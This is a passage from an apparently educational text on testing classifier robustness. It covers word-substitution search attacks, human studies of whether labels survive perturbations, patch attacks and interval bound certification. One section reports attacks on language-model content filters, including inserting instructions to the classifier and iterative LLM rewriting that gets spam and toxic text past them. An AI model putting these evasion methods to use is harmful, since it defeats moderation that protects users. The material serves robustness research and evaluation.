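Substitutions can also reverse a text's meaning. If a masked language model proposes "always" for the blank in "this restaurant ___ disappoints", the attacker could use it to replace "never". She can't insert or delete a "not", because every text in a substitution set has as many words as the original. Many attacks also leave the most common function words unchanged, which protects "not" but may not protect "never", "hardly" or "without". Counter-fitting helps only with the opposites it has separated.

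A negated phrase can also lose its meaning even when the "not" stays in place. In one review in Jia and colleagues' appendix, the reviewer can't wait till the film comes out on DVD. The attack changed this to "could n't wait unless this comes out", which is hard to interpret.

Grammatical errors are common because different forms of the same word tend to be neighbours. Morris and colleagues ran an automatic grammar checker on 3,115 texts produced by TextFooler and Alzantot's attack. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of Alzantot's. Many were errors that people rarely make. The checker flagged "a" or "an" before a plural, as in "a grates, lanky flick", 20 times in the originals and 294 times in the altered texts. It flagged the wrong verb form after words like "can't", as in "can't compares", 25 times in the originals and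 328 times in the altered texts.

Requiring a substitute to be the same part of speech doesn't guarantee correct grammar, because "compare" and "compares" are both verbs. A substitution that keeps the grammar correct may still change the meaning. Other substitutions break the grammar but leave the meaning clear, as in "The three leads was all good actors." Whether the set should include ungrammatical texts depends on the attacker. A student trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but an angry restaurant reviewer may not.

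### Greedy, genetic and gradient-guided search

Three kinds of search are common, and TextFooler uses the simplest, greedy search. It first estimates how important each word is to the model's answer. A common way is to delete the word and measure how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. The attack then goes through the words from most to least important and replaces each with the permitted word that lowers that confidence most. It stops when the model's predicted label changes.

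A greedy search is fast but can miss swaps that work only in combination. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.80. Changing either of two words alone raises that probability to 0.82, while changing both lowers it to 0.40. A greedy search that accepts only swaps that lower the probability will never find the pair.

Alzantot and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps many candidate texts and combines them. Theirs works as follows:

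1. Make 60 copies of the original and change one randomly chosen word in each, using the replacement that most favours the wrong label.
2. Ask the classifier for the probability of the wrong label for each copy. If it now gives any copy the wrong label, stop.
3. Keep the best copy. To fill the other 59 places, pick pairs of parents, favouring those with high probabilities.
4. Create a child from each pair by taking the word at each position from one parent or the other at random, then change one more word.
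5. Return to step 2, for up to 20 rounds.

The attacker needs to see the model's output probabilities but not its parameters. The researchers tested the attack on two models built from networks common at the time. One classified IMDB reviews with 90% accuracy. The other, which was 83% accurate, decided whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither, a task called textual entailment. The attacker could change only the second sentence.

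The attack succeeded on 97% of the correctly classified reviews and changed an average of 14.7% of the words. If the sample was typical, the review model's robust accuracy was only about 3%. A greedy version succeeded on 52% of the reviews. On textual entailment, the genetic attack succeeded 70% of the time. The sentences averaged nine words, so a 25% cap usually allowed only two changes. One attack succeeded by replacing only "runner" with "racer".

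TextFooler's results looked even stronger. In Morris and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on 85.0% to 95.1% of texts from five datasets, against BERT models that were better classifiers than those Alzantot and colleagues had attacked. To test how much of this success came from permissive rules, Morris and colleagues kept the search method but set stricter limits on substitutions. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of 0.98 and rejected new grammatical errors. They had chosen both similarity thresholds by asking people whether the meaning was preserved. The last two columns of the table show the results when they removed one of the new limits and kept the others.

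| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter rules | Stricter rules without word limit | Stricter rules without sentence limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% | 87.1% | 45.0% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% | 74.6% | 22.9% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% | 52.9% | 28.7% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 94.5% | 7.2% | 69.8% | 31.2% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 95.1% | 14.8% | 82.7% | 44.4% |

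The limit on individual words reduced the success rate the most. Removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points on every dataset, so TextFooler's success depended little on its bad grammar. The low success rates under the stricter rules may also be partly due to the limits of a greedy search.

Morris and colleagues also compared the two search methods under identical rules on the MR dataset. With TextFooler's rules, the greedy search succeeded 91.1% of the time and the genetic search 95.0%. With the stricter rules, the rates were 10.6% and 12.0%. The genetic search was slightly better both times but needed far more queries, about 3,226 per text against 77 under TextFooler's rules. Changing the search method changed the success rate by at most four points, while changing the substitution set changed it by about 80. TextFooler had appeared to be a better attack than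 Alzantot's mainly because its rules allowed more substitutions.

In its best case, a newer genetic attack by Singh and colleagues reduced a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE reduced it only to 27.6%. But the genetic attack changed almost twice as many words and had looser rules, so this comparison does not show which search is better either.

An attacker who sees only the chosen label can't tell whether a failed attempt came close, so she needs another approach. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes an attack that picks 30% of the positions at random and replaces the words there with random synonyms until the label changes. It then restores the original words one by one, starting with those that bring the text closest to the original, for as long as the label stays wrong. A genetic search then improves the result. This is closer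 to the restaurant reviewer's situation, because she learns only whether her draft appeared.

An attacker with full access to the model can use gradients, though not directly on words. The model first converts each word into a vector, and the attacker can compute the slope of the loss with respect to that vector. Write v(w) for the vector of word w and gᵢ for the slope at position i. Replacing xᵢ with w changes the loss by approximately

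$$g_i\cdot\big(v(w)-v(x_i)\big).$$

Suppose vectors have only two numbers, the slope is (0.5, −1) and the vector for "film" is (1, 2). Replacing "film" with "movie" at (1.2, 1.5) changes the loss by an estimated 0.5 × 0.2 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 0.6. Replacing it with "picture" at (2, 2.2) changes the loss by an estimated 0.5 × 1 + (−1) × 0.2 = 0.3, so the attacker would try "movie" first. She can rank every swap at every position this way after running the model once forwards and once backwards. But like the fast gradient sign method, the formula treats the loss as a straight line. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021) note in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* that such local estimates often miss the worst case.

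Dong and colleagues instead let the attacker use any weighted average of the permitted words' vectors at each position, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1. These averages form the smallest convex region that contains all the permitted words' vectors. The attacker can follow the gradient through this region as PGD does through a norm ball. But a point halfway between "film" and "movie" is not a word, so the method adds a penalty that pushes the weights towards a single word.

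The shape of this region affects how well adversarial training works. A standard model for IMDB had 1.0% accuracy under the genetic attack. Training it on the worst points in an L2 ball around the word vectors raised this to 20.1%, while training on the convex region raised it to 79.0%. A ball extends equally in all directions, including many that contain no synonyms.

### Misspellings, insertions and paraphrases

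A substitution set fixes the number and order of the words, so it excludes many of the ways a person would reword a text. The attacker can't replace "put up with" with "tolerate" or "film" with "motion picture". If her draft reads "the soup was awful", the set also excludes the misspelling "the soup was awfu1", the longer "the soup was awful, honestly" and the paraphrase "I have had better soup from a tin".

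Character edits are probably the easiest of these for an ordinary user to make. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) describe attacks that insert, delete or swap letters in the most important words. They also cite a study in which adding full stops and spaces to words lowered the toxicity scores from Perspective, a Google tool for moderating comments. Other attacks append a distracting sentence without changing the original words, or restructure a sentence while trying to keep its meaning.

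Dong and colleagues defend the focus on substitution by arguing that character edits and insertions usually make a text ungrammatical or unnatural, so a spelling or grammar checker can catch them, while substitutions are very hard to notice even for people. This is a good argument for careful substitutions, but the grammar checker's results for TextFooler show that many published ones are not careful enough. In addition, a spelling checker helps only if the website uses one.

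### Language models as classifiers

Most of these attacks targeted models trained for one task. Some newer filters instead ask a large language model whether a text is, for example, spam. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on five datasets of spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news. They compared several attacks on texts that the models had classified correctly. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the datasets.

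| Attack | What it changes | GPT-4o | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptAttack | Characters, words or sentences, following fixed instructions | 0–1.15% | 0–1.14% |
| CombinedAttack | Inserts instructions to the classifier | 0–5.81% | 38.14–100% |
| Static Deceptor | Rewrites freely, with feedback | 25.25–92.00% | 60.00–100% |
| Dynamic Deceptor | Rewrites freely, with feedback and new instructions each round | 47.36–96.81% | 61.28–100% |

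PromptAttack comes closest to a substitution attack, since one of its methods replaces words with synonyms. Sultana and colleagues conclude from its failure that minor changes do not easily mislead modern language models. This may be true, but the evidence for it is weak, because PromptAttack prompts a language model for a few kinds of edit instead of searching through thousands of combinations, as the genetic attack does.

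The researchers introduced the two Deceptor attacks. In the dynamic version, one language model explains why the classifier gave its answer, and another turns the explanation into rewriting instructions. A third follows them, and a fourth scores how similar the result is to the original. If the classifier still gives the right answer or the similarity is too low, the process repeats, up to eight times. The attacker sees only the classifier's label. With GPT-4o, the attack cost about seven cents per text.

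Some of the successful texts may have lost their content. When Llama-3-70B judged similarity for the static version, it gave high scores to many texts that were much shorter than the original spam and kept only fragments of it. The researchers therefore recommend GPT-4o as the judge. With GPT-4o running the dynamic attack against Llama-3-70B, the success rate was still between 47.81% and 93.10%.

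Both target models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. The attack also gets stronger as the language model that carries it out improves, whereas a list of eight neighbours stays the same. A spammer with access to such a model can ask for a complete rewrite, so she has little reason to restrict herself to synonyms.

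## Checking that the correct label survives inside the set

If a language model rewrites a spam message until a filter accepts it, but drops the advertisement, the spammer gains nothing and the filter is right to accept the new message. A test that compares the filter's answer with the original label still counts this as an error. The same problem can arise in a norm ball or a patch set, so somebody has to check that the original labels still apply.

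### Harmless changes outside, label changes inside

A constraint set can leave out changes that people would hardly notice, and it can admit changes that alter the correct answer. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that norm balls do both. (Sharif also led the eyeglass experiments.)

A slight rotation or shift is harmless but takes an image far outside the ball. Sharif and colleagues measured two CIFAR-10 images, a dog and a horse, that other researchers had slightly rotated and shifted. People could still recognise both animals, but a network labelled them as a cat and a truck. Each altered image differed from its original in at least 3,010 of its 3,072 values. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 and the L∞ distance at least 0.87, each roughly thirty times the usual budget. These distances are large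 because an L_p norm compares values at the same position, and when an edge moves by one pixel, dark values replace light ones all along it. Enlarging the ball to include such images would not help, since an L∞ ball of radius 0.87 around any original also contains a plain grey image.

If the set leaves out harmless changes, the score makes the model look safer than it is, and adversarial training omits those changes too. Sharif and colleagues say that the best defences for norm balls at the time failed against rotations and shifts.

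If the set includes changes that alter the correct label, the score can be too low or too high. Suppose that three of ten test images have sets containing an image that people would label differently. A perfect classifier changes its answer when people do, so it scores 70%. A classifier that labels all ten originals correctly and never changes its answer within a set scores 100%, but it succeeds on those three only by mislabeling some of the images in their sets.

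Adversarial training makes this problem worse. If its search for the worst input turns an image of a dog into a convincing image of a cat, the model is trained to label the cat as a dog. Sharif and colleagues compare this to poisoning the model.

### Images built to mislead people

To find out whether norm balls contain such images, Sharif and colleagues ran three online studies with 399 participants in total. Each study covered one norm and had three groups. One group saw original images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and the third saw images altered by about the same amount to fool people as well. Each participant sorted 25 images into ten classes. The table shows how often participants gave the original image's correct label.

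| Norm and images | Size of change | Originals | Altered to fool the network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST digits | 4.5–4.9% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits give the clearest result. A program changed about 38 of the 784 pixels on average, producing images that fooled the network but not people. A researcher then edited the same digits by hand with photo software, changing about 35 pixels, and almost nobody recognized the original digit. Participants were nearly as confident about these edited digits as about the originals. Anyone who had checked only the program's images would have concluded that the correct label survives throughout the set.

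For CIFAR-10, a program made both kinds of altered image within the same L2 or L∞ budget. It kept structural similarity (SSIM) high for one group's images and low for the other's. SSIM measures image quality and equals 1 for identical images.

These budgets were large, so the CIFAR-10 results do not apply directly to current benchmarks. An L∞ change of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255, and an L2 change of 6 is twelve times the usual 0.5. Sharif and colleagues found no accepted L2 limit in earlier work and chose 6 by experiment. At 0.1 in L∞, people's accuracy fell from 91% to 79% even on the images that were meant to look unchanged.

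The 57% for L2 probably understates how misleading images in that ball can be. Changing all 3,072 values by 0.1 produces an L2 change of 5.5, so the L2 ball of radius 6 contains the whole L∞ ball of radius 0.1. Yet people did worse on images from the smaller ball. This is another case of hardness inversion, this time for people rather than a model, although the two studies used different participants and separate random samples of images.

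Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, examined the standard budget of 8/255. Their best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images the model misclassified. The researchers called an image valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the model. The other invalid images were ambiguous.

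Removing the 727 images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%. This correction could only raise the score, because the team checked only the model's failures. They assumed that people would agree with the original labels of the 7,371 images the model classified correctly. If a perturbation had changed the correct label of one of those images, the model's unchanged answer would still count as a success.

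The raters were also few and belonged to the research team. By the study's figures, they mislabeled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack may not have caused all of the confusion. The study is still good evidence that the standard ball contains some images with the wrong label, but the share is uncertain. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports similar but informal evidence from CIFAR-100 at the same budget, where a lecture audience, given a short list of classes, agreed with the attack's incorrect target label.

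### Models that ignore real changes

An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer when the correct answer has stayed the same. Tramèr and colleagues studied the reverse, in which the correct answer changes and the model's does not. Let f(x) be the model's label for x, and let O(x) be the label people would give it. The attacker looks for an x′ within the budget such that

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{but}\quad O(x')\neq O(x).$$

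To find more examples like the changed 3 that people read as a 5, the researchers took MNIST images of other digits, then rotated, shifted and resized them to match the original as closely as possible. For L0, they copied over only the clusters of pixels needed to change the digit. For L∞, they moved the original towards the other digit as far as the limit allowed. One researcher also altered 50 digits by hand.

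Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Label changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, by program (successful changes averaged 26 pixels) | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

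Since the originals were a random sample, the result at the usual budget of 0.3 suggests that at least a fifth of the digits have an image inside the ball whose correct label differs from the original's. Such images may be extremely rare within the ball, but worst-case accuracy depends on rare images.

Robust models did especially badly on the images people had relabelled. For changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network matched people's new labels 33% of the time. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues never matched them, although its robust accuracy in the same ball was 92%. Tramèr and colleagues then trained more models with budgets from 0 to 0.4, and those with larger budgets matched people's labels less often. Even models trained for changes below 0.1 did worse than the undefended network.

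Ordinary test images do not reveal this problem because a cleaned-up dataset can contain shortcuts that predict the label more reliably than they do in the real world. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of the data in which each input includes two numbers. The first is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the correct label. The second is +1 or −1. The two signs match only slightly more than half the time in the real world, but 99% of the time in the cleaned dataset.

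A classifier that uses only the second number is 99% accurate on the dataset. It stays that accurate even if the attacker can change each number by 0.99, because she can't move +1 past zero. But she can move the first number from +0.5 to −0.49, which changes the correct label but not the classifier's output. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is a similar feature. It is a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8 in general, but it is a fairly good clue in MNIST and remains one under large L∞ changes.

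Training on rotated and shifted digits weakened such shortcuts and made models agree with people more often, but models trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended model.

The evidence from people covers only MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because no other image dataset had models with strong robustness. For photographs, they cite work in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes, and several ImageNet defences used that budget. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) studies much larger changes that leave the model's label the same, and notes that earlier comparisons between people and models had not covered them.

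### The limits of a better distance

Replacing L_p norms with SSIM, a measure closer to human judgement, does not remove the two faults. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between the horse and its slightly rotated copy. When they swapped one actor's face for another's in a portrait, the SSIM with the original was 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for the same portrait with random noise added.

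Setting a separate budget for each image would help with originals that are close to another class, but someone would have to find each budget. Combining measures can also fail. If an image must pass two tests and one of them rejects harmless rotations, the combination rejects them too. If passing one test is enough, the combination admits every label change that either test admits.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that no simple measure can avoid both faults unless the task itself is simple. A perfect distance would put every image with the original's label closer than any image with a different label. With such a distance, anyone could classify every new image correctly by keeping one example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest one. Finding the distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier. People who choose a constraint set have to accept some of each error,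 and need to know how much.

### Meaning, grammar and suspicion in text

A text can keep its correct label even if its meaning changes, so tests have to measure the two separately. Morris and colleagues tested texts from TextFooler and Alzantot's attack for meaning, grammar and suspicion. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 successful texts per combination of attack and dataset.

Raters compared the original and altered texts and said how far they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Morris and colleagues required an average of 4. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and Alzantot's attack 2.70. In one of TextFooler's changes, "hardly memorable" became "just memorable", which turns a criticism into something closer to praise.

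The automatic checker assessed grammar and had found new errors in half of TextFooler's texts. People judged suspicion by reading a shuffled mix of original and altered sentences from film reviews and guessing which ones a computer had altered. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They identified 57% of the altered sentences but also suspected 19% of the originals.

Morris and colleagues then used people's judgements to set the limits for a stricter attack. They showed raters pairs of words, asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning, and used the answers to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. They then produced texts at five levels of sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99, and chose 0.98 because raters agreed on average that texts at that level kept their meaning.

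With the new limits, average ratings for meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 on the three datasets that people rated. People's accuracy at spotting altered sentences fell to 58.8%. Attack success fell from 85–95% to 5–15%.

Some of the attacks lost in this drop may have preserved the meaning. TextFooler had fooled the model on one review by changing "a passable date film" to "a presentable date film", which seems a fair rewording. The same search found no successful text under the stricter limits, so they probably excluded this swap along with ones that change the meaning.

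Adversarial training gave some evidence that bad examples do harm. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 texts from TextFooler to one copy of a training set and 825 texts from the stricter attack to another. TextFooler's texts slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the stricter attack's texts slightly raised it. Quality may not be the only reason for the difference, because there were about nine times as many TextFooler texts. Neither set significantly improved robustness.

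In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people whether reviews of up to 50 words were positive or negative. Some of the reviews had been altered by one of nine word-changing attacks, all of them successful against a sentiment model. People gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered reviews and 88.78% of the unaltered ones.

| Attack | Original label | Suspected of being altered |
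|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| FGA, a faster version of Alzantot's attack | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Unaltered texts | 88.78% | 21.43% |

The last four attacks in the table did not differ significantly from the unaltered texts in how often people gave the original label. TextFooler therefore looks much better here than in the study of meaning. A review can lose details about a film and still be clearly negative. If the model only has to detect sentiment, many of TextFooler's successes are real errors by the model.

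BAE and CLARE, the two attacks with the lowest scores, both take their replacements from masked language models, so they may have replaced some words with their opposites. BAE's texts were among the least suspicious, yet people gave them the original label only slightly more often than chance. Because there were only two possible labels, the roughly 45% of answers that rejected the original label agreed with the model that BAE had supposedly fooled.

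The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the original label, although texts with more changes looked more suspicious and less clear. A tighter cap on changes might therefore do little to protect the label, and better lists of replacement words are more likely to help.

More recent work also finds large differences between attacks. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes a manual evaluation of one team's altered texts, all from one dataset. Of these, 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The team blamed replacements from masked language models for the changed meanings, and suspected that removing words had caused much of the nonsense. In *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), by contrast, people with experience of academic writing found synonym substitutions in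 papers hard to locate even when told that the text had been altered. That test measured whether people could find the changes, so it does not show that the papers still deserved the same reviews.

Automatic scores are still attractive because they take little effort to compute. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) guides its attack with a weighted sum of sentence similarity, the share of words changed, new grammatical errors and how predictable the text is to a language model. Good grammar can therefore make up for some lost meaning. The grammar score can also differ from people's judgement. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, an automatic checker found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while people who saw both versions said that 40.6% contained new errors.

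### Patches that cover the evidence

A patch can remove the evidence for a label without adding anything misleading. Imagine two photographs of speed limit signs that are identical except that one says 30 and the other 80. If the attacker covers the first digit, she can produce exactly the same images from either photograph. In the notation for patch sets, the originals x₁ and x₂ satisfy

$$(1-m)\odot x_1=(1-m)\odot x_2,$$

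so everything outside the patch is the same. Any classifier must give the same answer to both covered signs, and it will be wrong about at least one. Worst-case accuracy on this pair can't exceed 50%, however good the model is.

The attacker could also paint an 8 over the 3, and people would then read the sign as 80. If the task is to say what the picture shows, the correct label has changed. The legal limit is still 30, but a car can't determine this from the picture alone and would need a map or another sign. Testers therefore have to decide whether the label describes the picture or the place it shows.

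Whether a patch removes the evidence for the correct label depends on the classes as well as the patch. A square over the middle of a stop sign leaves the red octagon visible, which may be enough to tell it from a speed limit sign. But the outline of a speed limit sign doesn't distinguish it from signs with other limits. Saxena and colleagues found high error rates after blanking out the centre of signs, but they were measuring a network's errors, and people might still have been able to read some of the signs.

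Whether the label survives also depends on the size of the object. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which took an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same L2 size was invisible. They note that this can happen in any dataset with small objects, because a small change is enough to cover one. A patch that fills 2% of the picture might hide a distant bird completely but cover only a few feathers in a close-up.

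To check a patch position, the tester can fill it with plain grey and ask people for the label. If they can't give it, the tester should not expect the model to do so. If they can, the rest of the image contains enough evidence, but a misleading pattern might still change their minds, so the tester should also try patches that show part of an object from another class. People can't check all 784 positions of a 5 × 5 patch on every 32 × 32 image, so it makes sense to start with those that cover the most informative parts of the object.

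### A procedure for checking the label

The studies suggest a check that a small team could carry out before reporting a robustness score.

1. **Write the question for the raters.** Ask for the label the model is supposed to give, and allow "can't tell" as an answer. Asking whether an input looks altered measures something else. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) asked 330 people that question to relate ε to what people notice, but a visible change can leave the label intact. Asking whether two texts are "similar" is also a mistake, because Morris and colleagues found that people tend to say yes when the texts share most of their words.

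2. **Sample from the set.** Choose originals from every class and draw random altered inputs from their sets. If all of 300 independent random inputs keep their labels, the share that lose them is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. This says almost nothing about the worst case, so random sampling is only a start.

3. **Add inputs chosen to mislead people.** Edit some images by hand, and move others towards the nearest image of another class. Attacks on adversarially trained models are another source, since Bartoldson and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting images fool people more easily. For text, look for permitted swaps that reverse a judgement or weaken a negation. For patches, cover the part that distinguishes the object from its closest rival, then paint in the rival's version.

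4. **Include the model's successes.** Give raters altered inputs that the model classified with the original label as well as those that fooled it. Otherwise, the check will find correct answers that the score counted as errors but miss errors that it counted as correct.

5. **Have people label everything blind.** Mix in unaltered originals, and do not show anyone two versions of the same input or the model's answer. *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that score steps of mathematical reasoning, offers a good example. Three experts who did not know the attack type or the model's scores checked 500 altered chains of reasoning drawn from all three kinds of attack. The researchers measured how well the experts agreed and settled disputes by majority vote. More raters may be necessary for vaguer questions. In Morris and colleagues' study of meaning, only about five out of ten raters typically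 chose the most common answer.

6. **Compare the answers with those for the originals.** If people mislabel 11% of unaltered reviews and 28% of altered ones, the attack accounts for about 17 percentage points. Report the random inputs separately from the misleading ones. A single clear label change is enough to show that the set is too broad for that original, even if every random input was fine.

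7. **Shrink or reshape the set.** Lower ε if labels change throughout the ball, or give vulnerable images smaller budgets. Remove antonyms from word lists, and exclude patch positions that hide the evidence. If only a few originals are affected, it may be simpler to drop them from the test, as long as the same rule applies to the model's successes and failures.

8. **Check the new set with new inputs.** Search again for label changes, because the old examples may now lie outside the set while others remain inside. Also keep a list of harmless changes that the new set excludes, such as small rotations or good paraphrases, and test the model on them separately.

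## Finding and bounding the worst case in each set

After checking that the labels in a constraint set are correct, the tester still has to find the worst input in the set, or at least bound how bad it can be. This is hard when the classifier is a neural network. For a linear classifier, the tester can calculate the worst case exactly by hand, and the arithmetic shows how norm balls, patch sets and substitution sets differ.

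### An exact answer for a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and adds a constant b, called the bias. The total is the score:

$$s(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i+b.$$

The sign of the score determines the label. Suppose the input is a row of six grey pixels, all at 0.5, and the classifier has weights (1, −1, 1, −1, 3, 3) and a bias of −1.8. The weights add up to 6, so the score is 0.5 × 6 − 1.8 = 1.2. The positive label is correct, so the attacker wants a score below zero.

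With an L∞ budget of 0.08, she moves every pixel by 0.08 against its weight: down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. The score falls by 0.08 × (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 3) = 0.8, to 0.4. With an L2 budget of 0.2, her best change is proportional to the weights, and the score falls by 0.2 × √22, or about 0.94, to 0.26. Neither attack changes the label. As long as no pixel reaches black or white, the general formula is

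$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}s(x+\delta)=s(x)-\varepsilon\|w\|_q,\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

so q is 1 for an L∞ ball, 2 for an L2 ball and infinity for an L1 ball. Dividing the score by the size of the weights gives the budget at which the score reaches zero: 0.12 in L∞, 0.256 in L2 and 0.4 in L1. The L1 attacker would spend her whole budget on a pixel with weight 3.

A patch two pixels wide has five possible positions. Inside it, the attacker turns pixels with positive weights black and pixels with negative weights white.

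| Pixels covered | Fall in score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3 and 4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 4 and 5 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| 5 and 6 | 3.0 | −1.8 |

The patch fails at the three leftmost positions and succeeds at the other two, so anyone who tested only the left side would think the model was safe. Let dᵢ be the most that pixel i can lower the score, which is wᵢxᵢ for a positive weight and |wᵢ|(1 − xᵢ) for a negative one. The worst score over all permitted regions R is then

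$$s(x)-\max_R\sum_{i\in R}d_i.$$

For text, suppose each word has its own score. Jia and colleagues illustrate word substitution with a film review in which "best" becomes "better", "made" becomes "delivered" and "films" becomes "movies". The scores below are invented.

| Original word | Score | Replacement | Score | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| best | 2.0 | better | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| made | 0 | delivered | −0.2 | 0.2 |
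| films | 0.1 | movies | −0.1 | 0.2 |

With a bias of −1.0, the original text scores 1.1. The two most damaging swaps lower the score to 0.1, which is still positive, but all three lower it to −0.1. The model is therefore robust if the attacker may change at most two words, and not otherwise. If a(v) is the score of word v, the worst score without a cap is

$$b+\sum_i\min_{v\in S(x,i)}a(v).$$

### A box, a union of boxes and a product of lists

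An L∞ ball is a box, unlike the round L2 ball, so the linear calculation can handle one pixel at a time.

A patch set is a union of boxes, one for each position. Within a box, the pixels under the patch range from 0 to 1 and the rest stay fixed. To find the worst case, the tester solves each box separately and keeps the lowest score. A 5 × 5 patch on a 32 × 32 image takes 784 short calculations. The average of two images in the union can fall outside it. For example, if one image has a patch on the left and the other has a patch on the right, their average is changed on both sides, so a single-patch attacker couldn't submit it.

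A substitution set is a product of finite lists of words, one for each position in the text, so it resembles a box but is discrete, with no points between "films" and "movies". For a linear model, the worst word at each position can be found separately, so finding the worst case for a text with 32 positions and nine choices at each takes only 288 look-ups.

These shortcuts work because in a linear model the effect of one change doesn't depend on the others. In a network the effects interact, so adding them up no longer gives the worst case. Projected gradient descent and the other attacks search for inputs the model gets wrong but can't prove there are none. The methods that follow give proofs, usually by examining a larger and simpler set that contains S(x). If the model is right throughout the larger set, it is right throughout S(x), but if it is wrong somewhere in the larger set, the result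 for S(x) is inconclusive.

### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation keeps only a lowest and a highest possible value for each number in the network. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of inputs xᵢ with weights aᵢ and bias b, and each xᵢ lies between lᵢ and uᵢ. The sum then lies between μ − r and μ + r, where

$$\mu=\sum_i a_i\frac{l_i+u_i}{2}+b,\qquad r=\sum_i|a_i|\frac{u_i-l_i}{2}.$$

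For the six pixels under the L∞ budget, every value lies between 0.42 and 0.58. The formula gives 1.2 ± 0.8, which matches the exact answer. In a network, many units then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Since ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, applying it to both ends of the range gives the new range. These ranges are the inputs to the next layer, and the calculation continues layer by layer to the output. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, the network labels every image in the ball correctly. The calculation takes about as long as running the network twice.

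The ranges are exact for one layer but can be too wide after several, because they are calculated as if the values varied independently. Suppose a pixel lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two units both copy it. The next unit subtracts one copy from the other and adds 0.1. Its output is always 0.1, but interval arithmetic allows one copy to be 0.4 while the other is 0.6, so it gives a range from −0.1 to 0.3. A proof that the output stays positive would therefore fail, even though no attack could change the output.

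This excess grows with depth. Consider a layer that replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference. Applying it twice doubles both numbers, but interval arithmetic makes their ranges four times as wide. After ten pairs of these layers, the ranges are 1,024 times too wide. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, note that interval bounds can loosen exponentially with depth and don't suit deep architectures such as Transformers, the design behind today's language models.

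One remedy is to train the network so that its bounds are tight. The bounds on the outputs also give an upper bound on the worst loss, written here as L̄. Training then minimizes

$$(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,\bar L(\theta,x,y),$$

where κ sets how much the worst case counts. Adversarial training uses the loss at the worst input an attack finds, which may be too low. This method uses a bound that may be too high, but can't miss anything in the set.

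### A box around the word vectors

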